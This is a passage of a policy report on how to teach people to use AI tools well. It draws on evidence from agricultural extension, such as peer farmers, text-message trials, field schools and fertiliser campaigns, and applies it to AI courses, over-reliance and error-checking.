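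The experience of unrewarded peers in Malawi suggests that a champion needs paid time and an incentive to teach. A bonus based on how many colleagues use AI would be a mistake, since it would encourage use where AI does not belong. In Malawi, the first-year reward depended on a test of what other people had learned. An employer could do something similar by planting errors in AI output and rewarding the champion if colleagues catch more of them.

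The employer could also start with two champions in one team instead of one in each of two teams. If people need to hear from two colleagues before they change how they work, putting the champions together changes one team, while splitting them up may change neither.

Librarians and county agents are more like the Malawian officers because teaching is already part of their job. They can also reach people who have no employer to train them. In the first year in Malawi, unrewarded officers raised villagers' test scores by 18 to 20 points, more than any other kind of teacher, rewarded or not. BenYishay and Mobarak found this surprising, and it led to little adoption. This suggests that officials can explain a technique well without persuading people to use it. A librarian can explain why a chatbot invents references, but a roofer will probably learn more about AI estimates from another roofer.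 The librarian could invite one to teach.

Business advisers work with many small firms, so they know which owners have similar problems. An adviser helping the 14 accounting firms that lacked only knowledge could ask each one whose opinion it trusts on software, then train people at two firms that several others name. After three months, one of the two could host the rest for an afternoon. Its owner would do a real job on screen, with the client's details removed, and show what the tool got right and wrong.

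There is little good evidence on whether AI use spreads from person to person. The Danish and American surveys show more use where managers encourage it, which is different from learning from a colleague. In 2026 Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning reported a trial that comes closer to a field day. Some of the 515 start-ups in it saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found more uses for AI and later earned more revenue than the others. Start-ups are unusually willing to change, so the effect on an old family firm would probably be smaller.

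### How ready extension staff are

Most plans for public AI training assume that existing advisers can do much of the teaching. The main evidence on whether they are ready comes from the *2026 Extension Foundation National AI Report*, published by a non-profit that supports Cooperative Extension. For the report, Weibe, Patel and colleagues surveyed extension and research staff in 2025, held discussions with leaders from 66 universities, and met working agents at a conference in Savannah in February 2026.

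In the survey, 73% of respondents described their institution's leadership as enthusiastic or cautiously optimistic about AI. But 94% said their institution had created no new leadership post for AI, and 52% were unsure where its AI policy was heading. Most staff had no structured training and taught themselves or learned from colleagues, which matches what SeedAI's participants said.

The agents in Savannah were more doubtful. Leaders expected AI to save time, while agents said that checking its output could use up the time it saved. The agents also said that the rules were vague and that they had no free time to learn, and they asked for clearly defined skills and training during the working week. Some thought AI's use of energy and water conflicted with the conservation they teach.

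The survey is useful evidence of how agents feel, but only 47 people answered it, and two-thirds of them held leadership positions. Nobody tested whether agents could use AI well or spot a wrong answer. The Extension Foundation runs ExtensionBot and offers to help organise the national training it recommends, so it has an interest in concluding that more training is needed.

Before a hub sends agents to teach, it could give each one 20 AI answers about a subject the agent knows well, with errors in eight of them, and ask the agent to mark the mistakes. Agents who miss most of the errors need training first. The test is worth giving even to agents who have attended a training session, because most of the peers in Malawi learned little from theirs without a reward. The hub should not exclude agents who dislike AI, since they may be the best at teaching people to be careful with it.

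### What colleagues cannot see

Anyone walking past a field can see planting pits and, a few months later, the maize. AI use is much less visible. A colleague sees the finished letter but not the instructions behind it, the failed drafts or the wrong figure that somebody corrected.

People also hide their use of AI. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of employees admitted to doing so or to presenting AI's work as their own. They may have good reason, since Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed in experiments the same year that people rate colleagues who use AI as lazier and less competent. Few non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of being judged as a reason for not using AI, so the stigma probably does more to keep AI use hidden than to prevent it.

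A programme therefore can't rely on people picking up good habits by watching each other. It has to arrange for them to see the whole job, including checking the output. This need not take long, since a colleague can demonstrate an AI tool in ten minutes.

Peers may also spread mistakes. The Malawian teachers passed on a settled technique with exact dimensions for each pit, and a surveyor could check the result with a tape measure. Someone who never notices AI errors will sincerely tell colleagues that there are none, and will be persuasive for the same reasons the peer farmers were. So it makes sense for a peer to show which jobs the tool is good for, and for someone who has passed a test of spotting errors to teach people how to check the output.

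People may also need different numbers of contacts for these two lessons. Beaman and colleagues suggest that one contact may be enough for simple facts, such as whether a loan is available, and that people need more when results are hard to read. Trying a chatbot is free and quick, so hearing about it from one colleague is probably enough. The benefit of checking is much harder to notice, because it is a mistake that never reaches a client, so people may need to see several colleagues check before they start.

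## Choosing the channel: messages, calls, courses and chatbots

Even a good peer teacher reaches only a few dozen people. A government can text a million people in an afternoon for less than a cent each, but the recipients can't watch a demonstration or have someone correct them as they practise. Because texts cost so little, economists can afford very large trials, so they know quite precisely what texting achieves.

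### Six trials of text messages

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six randomised trials with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. A Kenyan public research agency ran one of the programmes, two non-profits jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farm supplies on credit, ran three. All six recommended lime, a cheap treatment for acid soil that few farmers there had used, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. Farmers received between one and 28 messages in a season.

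The economists judged the programmes mainly by what farmers bought. One Acre Fund had records of its customers' orders. In the other trials, farmers in both the message group and the comparison group received discount coupons, and shops recorded who used them.

The messages multiplied the odds that a farmer followed the recommendations by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of farmers would buy lime anyway, this ratio would raise the share to about 11.9%. It would raise a 2% rate to 2.4% and a 50% rate to 55%. Averaged directly across the six trials, the gain was about 2 percentage points.

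Some of the programmes appeared ineffective when assessed separately, but Fabregas and colleagues could not rule out that all six had the same effect on the odds. The public agency's trial had only about 800 farmers, and those who got its messages bought slightly less lime than the comparison group. A trial needs nearly 8,000 people to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12%. A state that tested a message about AI on a few hundred people would probably detect no effect, even if the message worked.

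The effect faded in the season after the messages stopped, when the odds ratio was 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertiliser, neither clearly different from no effect. Farmers who got messages again in the second season kept buying more lime, with an odds ratio of 1.29. The messages therefore seem to have worked partly as reminders. They also had about the same effect on farmers who already knew the products as on farmers who did not, which would be surprising if they worked only by informing people.

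In the trials, sending the same message twice worked somewhat better than sending it once, but more repeats had no clear further effect. In one trial, details about the acidity of the local soil taught farmers more about lime but did not lead more of them to buy it. Appeals to urgency, to the family or to what other farmers were doing made no consistent difference. In another trial, adding a call from a field officer who could answer questions made more farmers aware of lime but had no clear effect on purchases. Only 13% of farmers requested the call when they had to ask for it.

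In four trials, interviewers also asked farmers whether they had used lime. The odds ratio was about 19% higher in these surveys than in the purchase records. Farmers may have bought lime elsewhere, which could explain part of the gap. But among farmers in one trial who named a shop and said they had used lime without redeeming the coupon, 17% named a shop that had not stocked any, compared with 9% of the others. Some probably gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. People who have just received ten messages telling them to check a chatbot's answers are likely to do the same when asked whether they check them.

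### The cost of each extra adopter

Ten texts at $0.003 each cost 3 cents per person. If 2 more people in every 100 adopt the technique, each extra adopter costs $1.50 ($0.03/0.02). Fabregas and colleagues also arrive at $1.50, for three messages at a cent each.

This leaves out the fixed costs of writing and testing the messages and collecting phone numbers. Suppose they come to $200,000. A programme that texts 10,000 people would gain 200 adopters at about $1,000 each, while one that texts a million would gain 20,000 at $11.50 each. Text messages are therefore cheap per adopter only for an organisation that can reach many people.

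The economists compared the messages with two ways of promoting lime in person in western Kenya:

| Channel | Rise in lime purchases | Cost per extra adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Three text messages | 2 points | $1.50 |
| Bonuses for One Acre Fund's field officers | 13 points | $1.88 |
| Farmer field days | 4 points | $38 to $46 |

The field days cost $9 for each farmer who came, but the last figure includes only a fifth of that, as lime's share. The field officers got a day's training and 50 cents for each farmer who bought lime. They changed the behaviour of over six times as many people as the texts did. They cost almost as little because One Acre Fund already paid them to visit farmers and take orders, but a new organisation would have to pay their salaries too. By contrast, the $167 for each extra household that used pit planting in Malawi includes the cost of the whole programme.

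None of the six trials measured harvests. The economists estimated the benefits by combining the extra purchases with results from experimental plots, where 10 kilograms of lime added about 10 kilograms of maize. They calculated that a seven-message programme would return up to $46 for each dollar spent if each text cost a tenth of a cent. At a cent per text, the return would be about $4.60. The benefit is roughly 32 cents per farmer in both cases, so the ratio of 46 to 1 is due more to the low price of texts than to the size of the benefit. The estimate also assumes that lime works as well on ordinary farms as on experimental ones, whereas the Kenyan fertiliser package worked less well on ordinary farms. Kremer sits on the board of Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit organisation that runs phone services for farmers and paid for part of the research.

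A similar message about AI would need to be just as easy to act on and useful each time someone does. A warning about cloned voices meets both conditions. If it raised the share of recipients who call back before sending money by 2 percentage points, that would be 20,000 more people for every million recipients.

### Recorded calls and videos

Voice services can convey more than a text message, and farmers who cannot read can use them. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, tested one with 1,200 cotton-growing households in Gujarat, in western India. A third of the households got a weekly recorded message and a free phone line where they could record a question and later hear an agronomist's answer. Another third got the same service plus a yearly in-person session of about two and a half hours. The rest got neither.

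Farmers liked the service. Nearly 90% of them called the line over two years, and the average farmer made 22 calls. They relied less on pesticide dealers for advice, and their use of recommended cotton inputs rose by 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much farmers differ from each other). This small increase was no longer statistically significant after the economists adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. They found no consistent gain in harvests or profits. The yearly in-person session rarely made any difference.

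An earlier draft, *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice* (2016), reported 28% higher cumin yields, 8.6% higher cotton yields for farmers who got reminders, and a return of $10 on each dollar. In the journal version, Cole and Fernando no longer claimed a general gain in yields and thought their trial was too small to detect one. A funder who acted on the draft would have expected far more than the final evidence supports.

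Farmers in Gujarat used their hotline eagerly, while fewer than 1% of One Acre Fund's farmers in East Africa called the free hotline that came with its texts. One Acre Fund's hotline was for questions about lime, and its farmers already had field officers to ask, whereas the Gujarat hotline took any farming question. A helpline for people who have taken an AI course may therefore get more use if they can ask about whatever they are working on that day.

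The best evidence on voice advice at scale comes from the Indian state of Odisha. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to register for a service that the state government ran with PxD. In the first season, the average invited farmer answered 55% of the calls and listened to about half of each one, hearing less than a third of the content, or about 28 minutes.

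Even so, farmers' knowledge and practices improved by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations over two years. Rice yields rose by 1.7% and total harvests by 4.1%, and farmers were less likely to lose much of their crop. The gains were largest where heavy rain had flooded fields, but the service did not help after sudden river floods. These figures come from farmers' own reports. Estimates from satellite images showed a gain in the first year and none in the second, which the economists attribute to out-of-date measurements of the planted area. One of the four economists sits on PxD's board and two work for PxD.

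A gain of a few per cent is worth having when the service costs so little. According to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion article by members of the project, the annual cost per farmer has fallen from 70 cents in 2021, when the service had 1.4 million users, to 15 cents now, with nearly 7 million.

Videos can also show how to do something. In Uganda, Bjorn Van Campenhout, David Spielman and Els Lecoutere (2021) showed maize farmers a short video about better methods. The share using chemical fertiliser rose by 5 percentage points, and the farmers reported harvests about 10% larger. Adding recorded phone advice or text messages made little further difference. In India, Digital Green, a non-profit organisation, films farmers demonstrating techniques to other farmers. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, puts the cost at about $3.50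 for each practice a farmer changes, compared with about $35 for conventional extension.

### Chatbots for farmers

Digital Green's newer product, Farmer.Chat, is an AI chatbot that answers farmers' questions in their own language. By 2024 it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers, or about 20 each, according to *Farmer.Chat* (2024). *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, later reported 165,000 farmers and 200 million questions in a year. That would average more than three questions per user per day, so the 200 million figure is probably a mistake.

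Even correct counts would not show whether anyone farmed differently. 60 Decibels' *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025), a survey of Farmer.Chat's users, warns that registrations and downloads do not reflect farmers' experience. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) covers five AI advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, but its survey of 800 farmers measured their satisfaction rather than changes in how they farmed. In a small pilot reported in *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers with soil sensors in their fields had a dashboard for 15 days and then a WhatsApp chatbot for 15 days. They had mostly stopped looking at the dashboard by the second week but used the chatbot almost every day. This is a good reason to prefer a chatbot to a dashboard, though 15 days is too short to rule out the possibility that farmers used the chatbot because it was new.

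Trials that measure more than use are under way, but none appears to have published results by early December 2026. The largest, described in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), covers 3,000 farmers in 600 Kenyan villages. Staff help farmers in half of the villages install Farmer.Chat, and the researchers will measure farming practices, yields and income until March 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, a trial in 240 Nigerian villages, will measure yields and spending on fertiliser.

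Two other projects combine a chatbot with a person. In *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, extension agents in some villages learn to use the chatbot, and agents in other villages also introduce it to farmers. A third group of villages gets neither treatment. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a Kenyan pilot that works through local farm entrepreneurs.

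In the closest finished trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan small business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, their revenue and profit did not change. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser. Today's models give much better advice, but a struggling owner may still ask the wrong question or lack the money to act on the answer. Pethe makes a similar point with the example of a Kenyan farmer who learns from an app that fall armyworm is eating her maize but can't afford the spray.

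Answering questions is now a small part of the cost of an AI service for farmers. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the total at about $1.50 per farmer a year, most of it for registering farmers and getting them to use the service. Accuracy also takes work. When Digital Green tested unmodified models, it got generic and unsupported advice (*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026)).

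### Trials of training in AI

There are far fewer trials of AI training than of farm advice, and most of the AI trials measured results on the day of the training. The Danish experiment that showed workers how much time ChatGPT could save them changed their beliefs slightly but did not change their use of it.

A very short lesson can do more when people already have the tool open in front of them. In *Training for Technology* (2026), 164 law students took an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no access to AI, some could choose to use it, and some could choose to use it after about ten minutes of training. Compared with access alone, training raised the share of students who used AI from 26% to 41% and raised marks by 0.27 grade points, about a third of a letter grade. Access alone did not raise marks. The lesson seems to have worked mainly by persuading more students to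 use the tool, although the study was too small to be sure.

Encouraging use does harm when the tool is wrong. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave Boston Consulting Group consultants a problem designed so that GPT-4 would mislead them. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who also had a short overview of prompt writing.

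How people use AI can matter as much as whether they use it. At a large American retailer, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees the same AI tool and varied only how they were told to work with it. Those who had to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than employees left to their own methods. Others received training that presented AI as a partner in thinking, and their best documents were better than the best from the other groups. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, describe these results as associations, so designing a course around them would be unwise. Still, the results for the pair procedure suggest that structure can hinder people's work.

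The evidence for longer training is weaker. In 2025 Google reported on British pilots in which workers got a few hours of training and explicit permission to use AI. Among women over 55, weekly use rose from 17% before the training to 56% three months later. Most studies can't show a change lasting that long. But the pilots had no comparison group, many people were starting to use AI in those months anyway, and Google sells AI.

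In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered randomly chosen secondary-school students six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. These students scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That is a big effect for six weeks, but that group had no extra lessons, so part of the effect may be due to the added teaching time. Of these trials, only the one that showed case studies to start-ups measured participants' revenue.

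No trial has compared courses of different lengths with the same content, so we don't know whether five hours is better than one. Two registered trials should help show which forms of support work. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a planned test of nudges and training for employees who have AI at work but do not use it. In *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026), every branch of a lender gets the standard training and an AI tool for assessing loan applications, and some branches also get a colleague whose job is to help the others use the tool.

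### What a 90-minute course can change

A 90-minute course such as Canada's can probably get some people to try AI sooner, provided they have access and a task to use it for. It can also teach a few fixed rules, such as which personal information to keep out of a chatbot. People's knowledge tends to change more than their behaviour. In the East African trials, the share of farmers who knew what lime was for rose by 8 percentage points, while the share who followed the advice rose by 2.

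A 90-minute course seems much less likely to give people lasting judgement. It has time for perhaps three or four practice tasks, and the lessons from one task may not carry over to the next product. If the effects fade as those of the farm messages did, most of the change in habits will be gone within a few months unless people are reminded.

The public budget also hides the main cost, which is the learners' time. If an hour is worth $30, a 90-minute course costs each person $45. Dividing that by the gain in use gives the cost of each extra user:

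| Extra people using AI because of the course | Cost in learners' time per extra user |
|---|---|
| 15 in 100 | $300 |
| 5 in 100 | $900 |
| 2 in 100 | $2,250 |

The first row uses the law students' gain, which is probably optimistic because they had the tool and a reason to use it within minutes. If a ten-minute lesson achieved the same 15 points, it would cost $33 in time per extra user. A course designer should therefore ask what learners gain from the other 80 minutes. If the aim is to get people started, practice is a better use of that time than explaining how AI works. Learners could bring their own task, then look for errors the teacher has planted in an AI answer and find out at once which they missed. Two text messages a few weeks later could remind them to keep checking. Nobody has tested this combination, but the messages would add only a few cents to the cost.

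### Matching the channel to the goal

A message suits a goal if one instruction is right for nearly everyone, people can follow it without help, and they can act soon after reading it. It should go out just before people decide, as One Acre Fund's texts did before farmers placed their orders, and be repeated a few days later and the next season. A good message for January is "Look up this year's tax rates yourself, because chatbots may give last year's", which, unlike "Use AI responsibly", tells people what to do.

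People need practice with feedback when they can't tell from the result whether they did the job well, such as when they miss errors in AI answers. Software can give this feedback without a teacher by planting errors for learners to find and marking their answers. A chatbot could also write new exercises for each trade, as long as someone checks the answer key.

A person is necessary when the right advice depends on facts that the learner would not think to mention, or when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reported that a farmer in Chuzhou, China, had followed a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests without checking it and destroyed his sesame seedlings. An agronomist would have asked what was growing in the field. African extension officers told Davis and colleagues that much of their work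 is asking such questions, because farmers often do not begin with the real problem. This is plausible, though only about 30 officers took part and they have an interest in the answer.

Adding a person does not always help. The field officers' phone calls and the yearly sessions in Gujarat changed little, while One Acre Fund's officers raised lime sales a great deal. The callers mostly repeated what the texts had already told farmers. One Acre Fund's officers on bonuses could take orders as well as give advice, which removed a step. An AI adviser who visits a firm should likewise finish something during the visit, such as setting up an approved product or agreeing with the owner which files must stay out of it.

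Chatbots are a middle option between messages and contact with a person. They suit questions that users already know to ask, where a wrong answer is easy to notice and correct. They are suitable for drafting a letter, for example, but not for choosing a herbicide. Messages can also list the decisions that users should take to a person first.

For the 100 accounting firms in the earlier example, this would mean texting all of them before the tax deadline about checking rates. The 14 that lacked only knowledge would still get the afternoon of practice, and the 30 that could not put client files into a chatbot would get a visit from someone who can read their contracts.

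## Teaching people when not to use a tool

Most of the programmes described so far tried to get people to use more of something, such as lime, hybrid seed or AI. Teaching people to use less is harder, and extension services began doing it only after their own advice had contributed to overuse.

### How rice farmers came to spray too much

From the late 1960s, the Indonesian government offered rice farmers new seed, fertiliser and pesticide as a package on credit, with fixed dates for spraying. Harvests rose greatly, but because the pesticide came with everything else, farmers could not easily tell whether it had helped. By the mid-1980s, subsidies covered about four-fifths of the pesticide's price.

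Meanwhile the brown planthopper, a small insect that sucks sap from rice, became a national problem. Outbreaks in the 1970s destroyed enough rice to feed more than two million people for a year, and spraying had made them worse. In 1996 William Settle and colleagues explained part of why. Early in the season, before many pests arrive, spiders and other predators live on harmless insects that feed on rotting plants. Spraying at that stage kills both the predators and their food. The planthopper lays its eggs inside the rice stem, where most sprays do not reach them, so the young hatch into a field with few enemies. The farmer sees more planthoppers and sprays again, and the insects that survive each round are those that tolerate the poison.

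Integrated pest management replaces the fixed dates with a comparison between the cost of spraying and the value of the crop it would save. In an invented example, a spray costs $12 a hectare and would stop insects from eating $25 worth of rice, so a farmer who knows nothing about the spiders would spray. But suppose that killing the spiders also creates a one-in-four chance of an outbreak that destroys $100 worth of rice. That adds an expected loss of $25, which brings the real cost of spraying to $37, so the farmer should wait.

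Even the $37 figure leaves out harm to other people. Hired workers breathe in the spray, neighbouring fields lose their predators too, and families downstream use the water. In 1993, Agnes Rola and Prabhu Pingali calculated that not spraying was usually the most profitable choice in the Philippines once they counted the cost of farmers' own illnesses.

### A season in a farmer field school

The idea that less pesticide can mean more rice contradicted what farmers had heard from dealers and officials for years, so the field schools let farmers test it. Waddington and White (2014), in *Farmer field schools*, a review for the evaluation funder 3ie, describe the standard design. A facilitator first trains for a whole season. The farmers then meet weekly, as in Indonesia, and work in groups of five. A typical session goes like this:

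- Each group walks into the field, examines a sample of plants, counts the pests and predators, and notes the water level and the weather.
- The group draws what it found on a large sheet of paper.
- The group decides whether the field needs anything that week and defends its decision to the others.
- The facilitator asks questions instead of giving the answer, then runs an exercise or introduces a special topic.

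In one common exercise, farmers shut a spider and some planthoppers in a netted pot and count the survivors later. In another, they cut leaves off young rice to imitate insect damage and find that the plants recover. Ideally the school also grows two plots side by side, one managed in the usual way and one according to the weekly decisions, and compares their costs and harvests.

Only a quarter of the projects in the review reported having a plot farmed in the usual way. Many facilitators were extension workers who had spent their careers giving instructions, and some kept lecturing.

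### What the schools achieved

By 2014 field schools had trained about 12 million farmers in 90 countries. In China, Pakistan and the Philippines, farmers who attended the schools used 23% less pesticide than neighbours who did not. Across the projects with usable data, yields rose by 13% on average and profits per unit of land by 19%. Waddington and White rated 80% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and those studies tended to report larger effects. None of the studies assigned farmers or villages at random.

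Neighbours of trained farmers did not learn more, spray less or harvest more. In a few places, simple practices spread to neighbouring cotton growers, who later gave most of them up. Indian farmers who heard about the methods from trained farmers did not feel confident enough to use them. This is what one would expect if the skill comes from weeks of observing insects, which trained farmers can't pass on in conversation. When neighbours don't use the methods, trained farmers also get weaker results, because pests breed in the neighbours' fields and move across.

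Without that spread, the benefits to the people who attend have to cover the schools' costs. Most schools cost $20 to $40 per farmer, before counting the farmers' time. In India, a school covered its costs within a year if 90% of its graduates kept up the practices. If only 30% did, those graduates had to continue for at least three years. In China, where farms are very small, even 90% was not enough to cover the costs in the first year.

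Evaluators had studied only two national programmes, in Indonesia and Vietnam, and found no significant effect in either. Waddington and White mainly blame the difficulty of finding and training enough good facilitators.

In 1994 K. L. Heong, Monina Escalada and colleagues began a much simpler campaign in Vietnam's Mekong Delta, using leaflets, posters and radio plays. It asked farmers to test one rule, that rice does not need spraying against leaf-eating insects in the first 40 days. Within three years, farmers in the campaign area had cut their spraying from about 3.4 times a season to 1.6. The researchers did not assign villages at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The rule was short enough to pass on, and any farmer could check it by leaving a corner of the field unsprayed.

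### The argument over Indonesia

The Indonesian programme's own monitoring team reported that pesticide spending fell by 60% after the training. *Sending Farmers Back to School*, a World Bank study by Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2003), found no such effect using surveys of the same 320 Javanese households in 1991 and 1999. Of these households, 112 had attended a field school, 156 had not attended but lived in villages with a school, and 52 lived in five villages without one.

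Pesticide spending rose in all three groups over the eight years, and yields fell. The economists compared how fast each group's results had changed before and after its village got a school, and found no significant improvement for graduates or their neighbours. They also found that the farmers who attended had been doing better than others before any training, which may explain why simpler comparisons made the schools look so good.

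Feder and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Money for the schools often arrived too late for the planting season, and the quality of trainers probably fell as the programme spread to tens of thousands of villages. Pesticide made up less than 10% of a rice farmer's costs, so farmers had little to gain from attending to it. The course was also complicated. Feder and colleagues recommend a shorter one with simple decision rules, and radio and other mass media for the most important messages.

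Yamazaki and Resosudarmo (2007), in *Does sending farmers back to school have an impact?*, reanalysed the same data and objected to the original statistical model. More than half of the graduates had attended a later school in a village that already had one, so they had been neighbours of graduates before graduating themselves. The model did not allow for this. It also assumed that any benefit would keep growing, so it could easily miss one that came early and then faded.

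With a different model, they estimated that the schools raised rice yields by 48% to 66% for graduates and by 35% to 52% for neighbours, and that these gains shrank every season. They found lower pesticide spending in only one of three versions of the analysis, and their own test favoured a different version.

The first study may have missed a temporary gain from the schools, but the later estimates are arguably too large to believe. In the raw figures, yields fell by roughly 9% to 14% among graduates and 17% in villages without a school. The comparison included only five such villages, so one village's bad luck could account for much of the gap. The data do not settle whether the schools helped for a season or two, but they give no good reason to think that the national programme cut pesticide use for long.

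### Two attempts to cut fertiliser use in China

Chinese farmers have had a similar problem with nitrogen fertiliser, which pollutes water and adds to greenhouse gases when they apply too much. China used an average of about 305 kilograms per hectare a year, according to Nature Asia, while agronomists recommend closer to 150 to 180 for one cereal crop.

For *Assessing the impact of farmer field schools on fertiliser use in China* (2015), Burger, Fu and colleagues ran the kind of randomised trial that the 3ie review had found missing. The agriculture ministry held field schools in half of 56 rice-growing villages in Anhui province and half of 36 tomato-growing villages in Hebei. The economists compared average nitrogen use before and after:

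| Kilograms of nitrogen per hectare | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, farmers at field schools | 180 | 147 |
| Rice, villages without schools | 174 | 137 |
| Tomatoes, farmers at field schools | 368 | 482 |
| Tomatoes, villages without schools | 501 | 488 |

They concluded that the schools had no significant effect on average use for either crop. The two groups of tomato farmers had very different levels of use at the start and almost the same level at the end, so the increase among the trained farmers is weak evidence about the training's effect.

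Before the course, the average rice farmer was not overusing nitrogen. The schools recommended 165 to 180 kilograms, and the trained farmers' average was already in that range. The course seems to have brought rice farmers somewhat closer to the recommended range, mostly because those who had used the least used more. Delivery also varied a great deal. Some local officials took little interest, many farmers were away at other jobs, and fertiliser dealers ran their own training sessions. The schools cost $100 to $130 per farmer.

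The other attempt was much bigger. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Pursuing sustainable productivity with millions of smallholder farmers*, report that from 2005 to 2015 about 20.9 million farmers in 452 counties adopted better methods for growing maize, rice and wheat. Their yields were about 11% higher than they would have been without the campaign, and they used 15% to 18% less nitrogen. The researchers value the extra grain and saved fertiliser at $12.2 billion, or nearly $600 per farmer over the decade.

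Part of the difference may come from how the results were measured. The campaign saved 1.2 million tonnes of nitrogen on 37.7 million hectares, or about 32 kilograms per hectare. The trained rice farmers in Anhui also cut their use by 32 kilograms, but farmers in villages without schools cut theirs by 37, so the reduction can't be attributed to the training. The campaign did not randomly assign its 20.9 million farmers, and those who took up the advice may have been more willing to change than others.

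Even so, selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise in yields together with a fall in fertiliser on that scale. The campaign did several things that the field schools did not. It lasted ten years instead of one season, based its advice on more than 13,000 local field trials, and promised farmers a bigger harvest as well as a smaller bill. *Agricultural sustainability project reached 20.9 million smallholder farmers across China* (Baillie, 2018) reports that the campaign also enlisted 130,000 people from agricultural businesses, who helped to design fertilisers to match the advice. Farmers who bought the new products got a better mix without having to calculate one. In Anhui, by contrast, the dealers were competing with the trainers. *Improving future agricultural sustainability by optimizing crop distributions in China* also credits heavy government subsidies and incentives. No study has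 separated these influences, so a funder can't conclude that copying only the teaching would bring similar results.

### Three ways AI use goes wrong

People misuse AI in at least three ways, and each needs a different response.

| Harm | Example | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | A bookkeeper sends a client a wrong tax figure from a chatbot | Practice at catching errors, and time to check |
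| Careless exposure of private data | A receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a free chatbot | One fixed rule and an approved product |
| Deliberate misuse | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice to get money | Law enforcement, safeguards in products, and warnings to likely victims |

Over-reliance on AI is the closest parallel to unnecessary pesticide spraying. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. Relying on AI for everything can also weaken a person's skills.

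As with insects, the right response to possible chatbot errors is sometimes to do nothing. A check is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of an error times the share of errors it catches times the cost of an error. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a check catches 90% of those errors but takes five minutes of a bookkeeper's time, worth $3.33. If an error in a routine letter costs $20, the check prevents only 36 cents of losses on average. If an error in a tax figure costs $1,000, it prevents $18. But if the client bears $900 of that $1,000, the check saves the bookkeeper only $1.80, so skipping it looks sensible to the bookkeeper. Training can correct the bookkeeper's estimate of the error rate, but it can't shift the client's share of the loss to the bookkeeper.

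Knowing to keep private data out of public chatbots takes much less judgement. In 2023 Samsung temporarily barred its staff from using public chatbots after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Most people can learn not to do this from a short rule, without a season of practice, provided their employer also gives them a product they may use for confidential work.

### Whether training helps people catch errors

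Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Because the errors affected only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

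All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. But it shows that they were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, many times the length of Canada's 90-minute public course. Telling such doctors to avoid AI would also be a mistake because, as KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) points out, it can help them greatly when its advice is right.

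Shorter lessons have had mixed results. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some secondary-school students a text about ChatGPT's abilities and limits, then had them solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students accepted wrong suggestions about 52% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct suggestions. They became more suspicious but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather like the farmers in Bangladesh who stopped using phosphate when the card recommended a little.

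*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports more encouraging results. After a brief workshop, middle-school students doing science problems with a chatbot were less likely to accept vague prompts, judged its answers more carefully and asked more follow-up questions. Their final scores were modestly better, though still low. The workshop taught them what to do when an answer seemed inadequate, which may be why it worked better than a written warning. The researchers do not claim that the effect lasted.

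Training can also raise confidence more than skill. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who played the part of an AI system in training rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did (55.2 against 51.4). These self-ratings don't measure whether they could spot a wrong answer. In another recent study, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with ChatGPT. The participants did better than people usually do without it but overestimated their scores. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that courses cause overconfidence.

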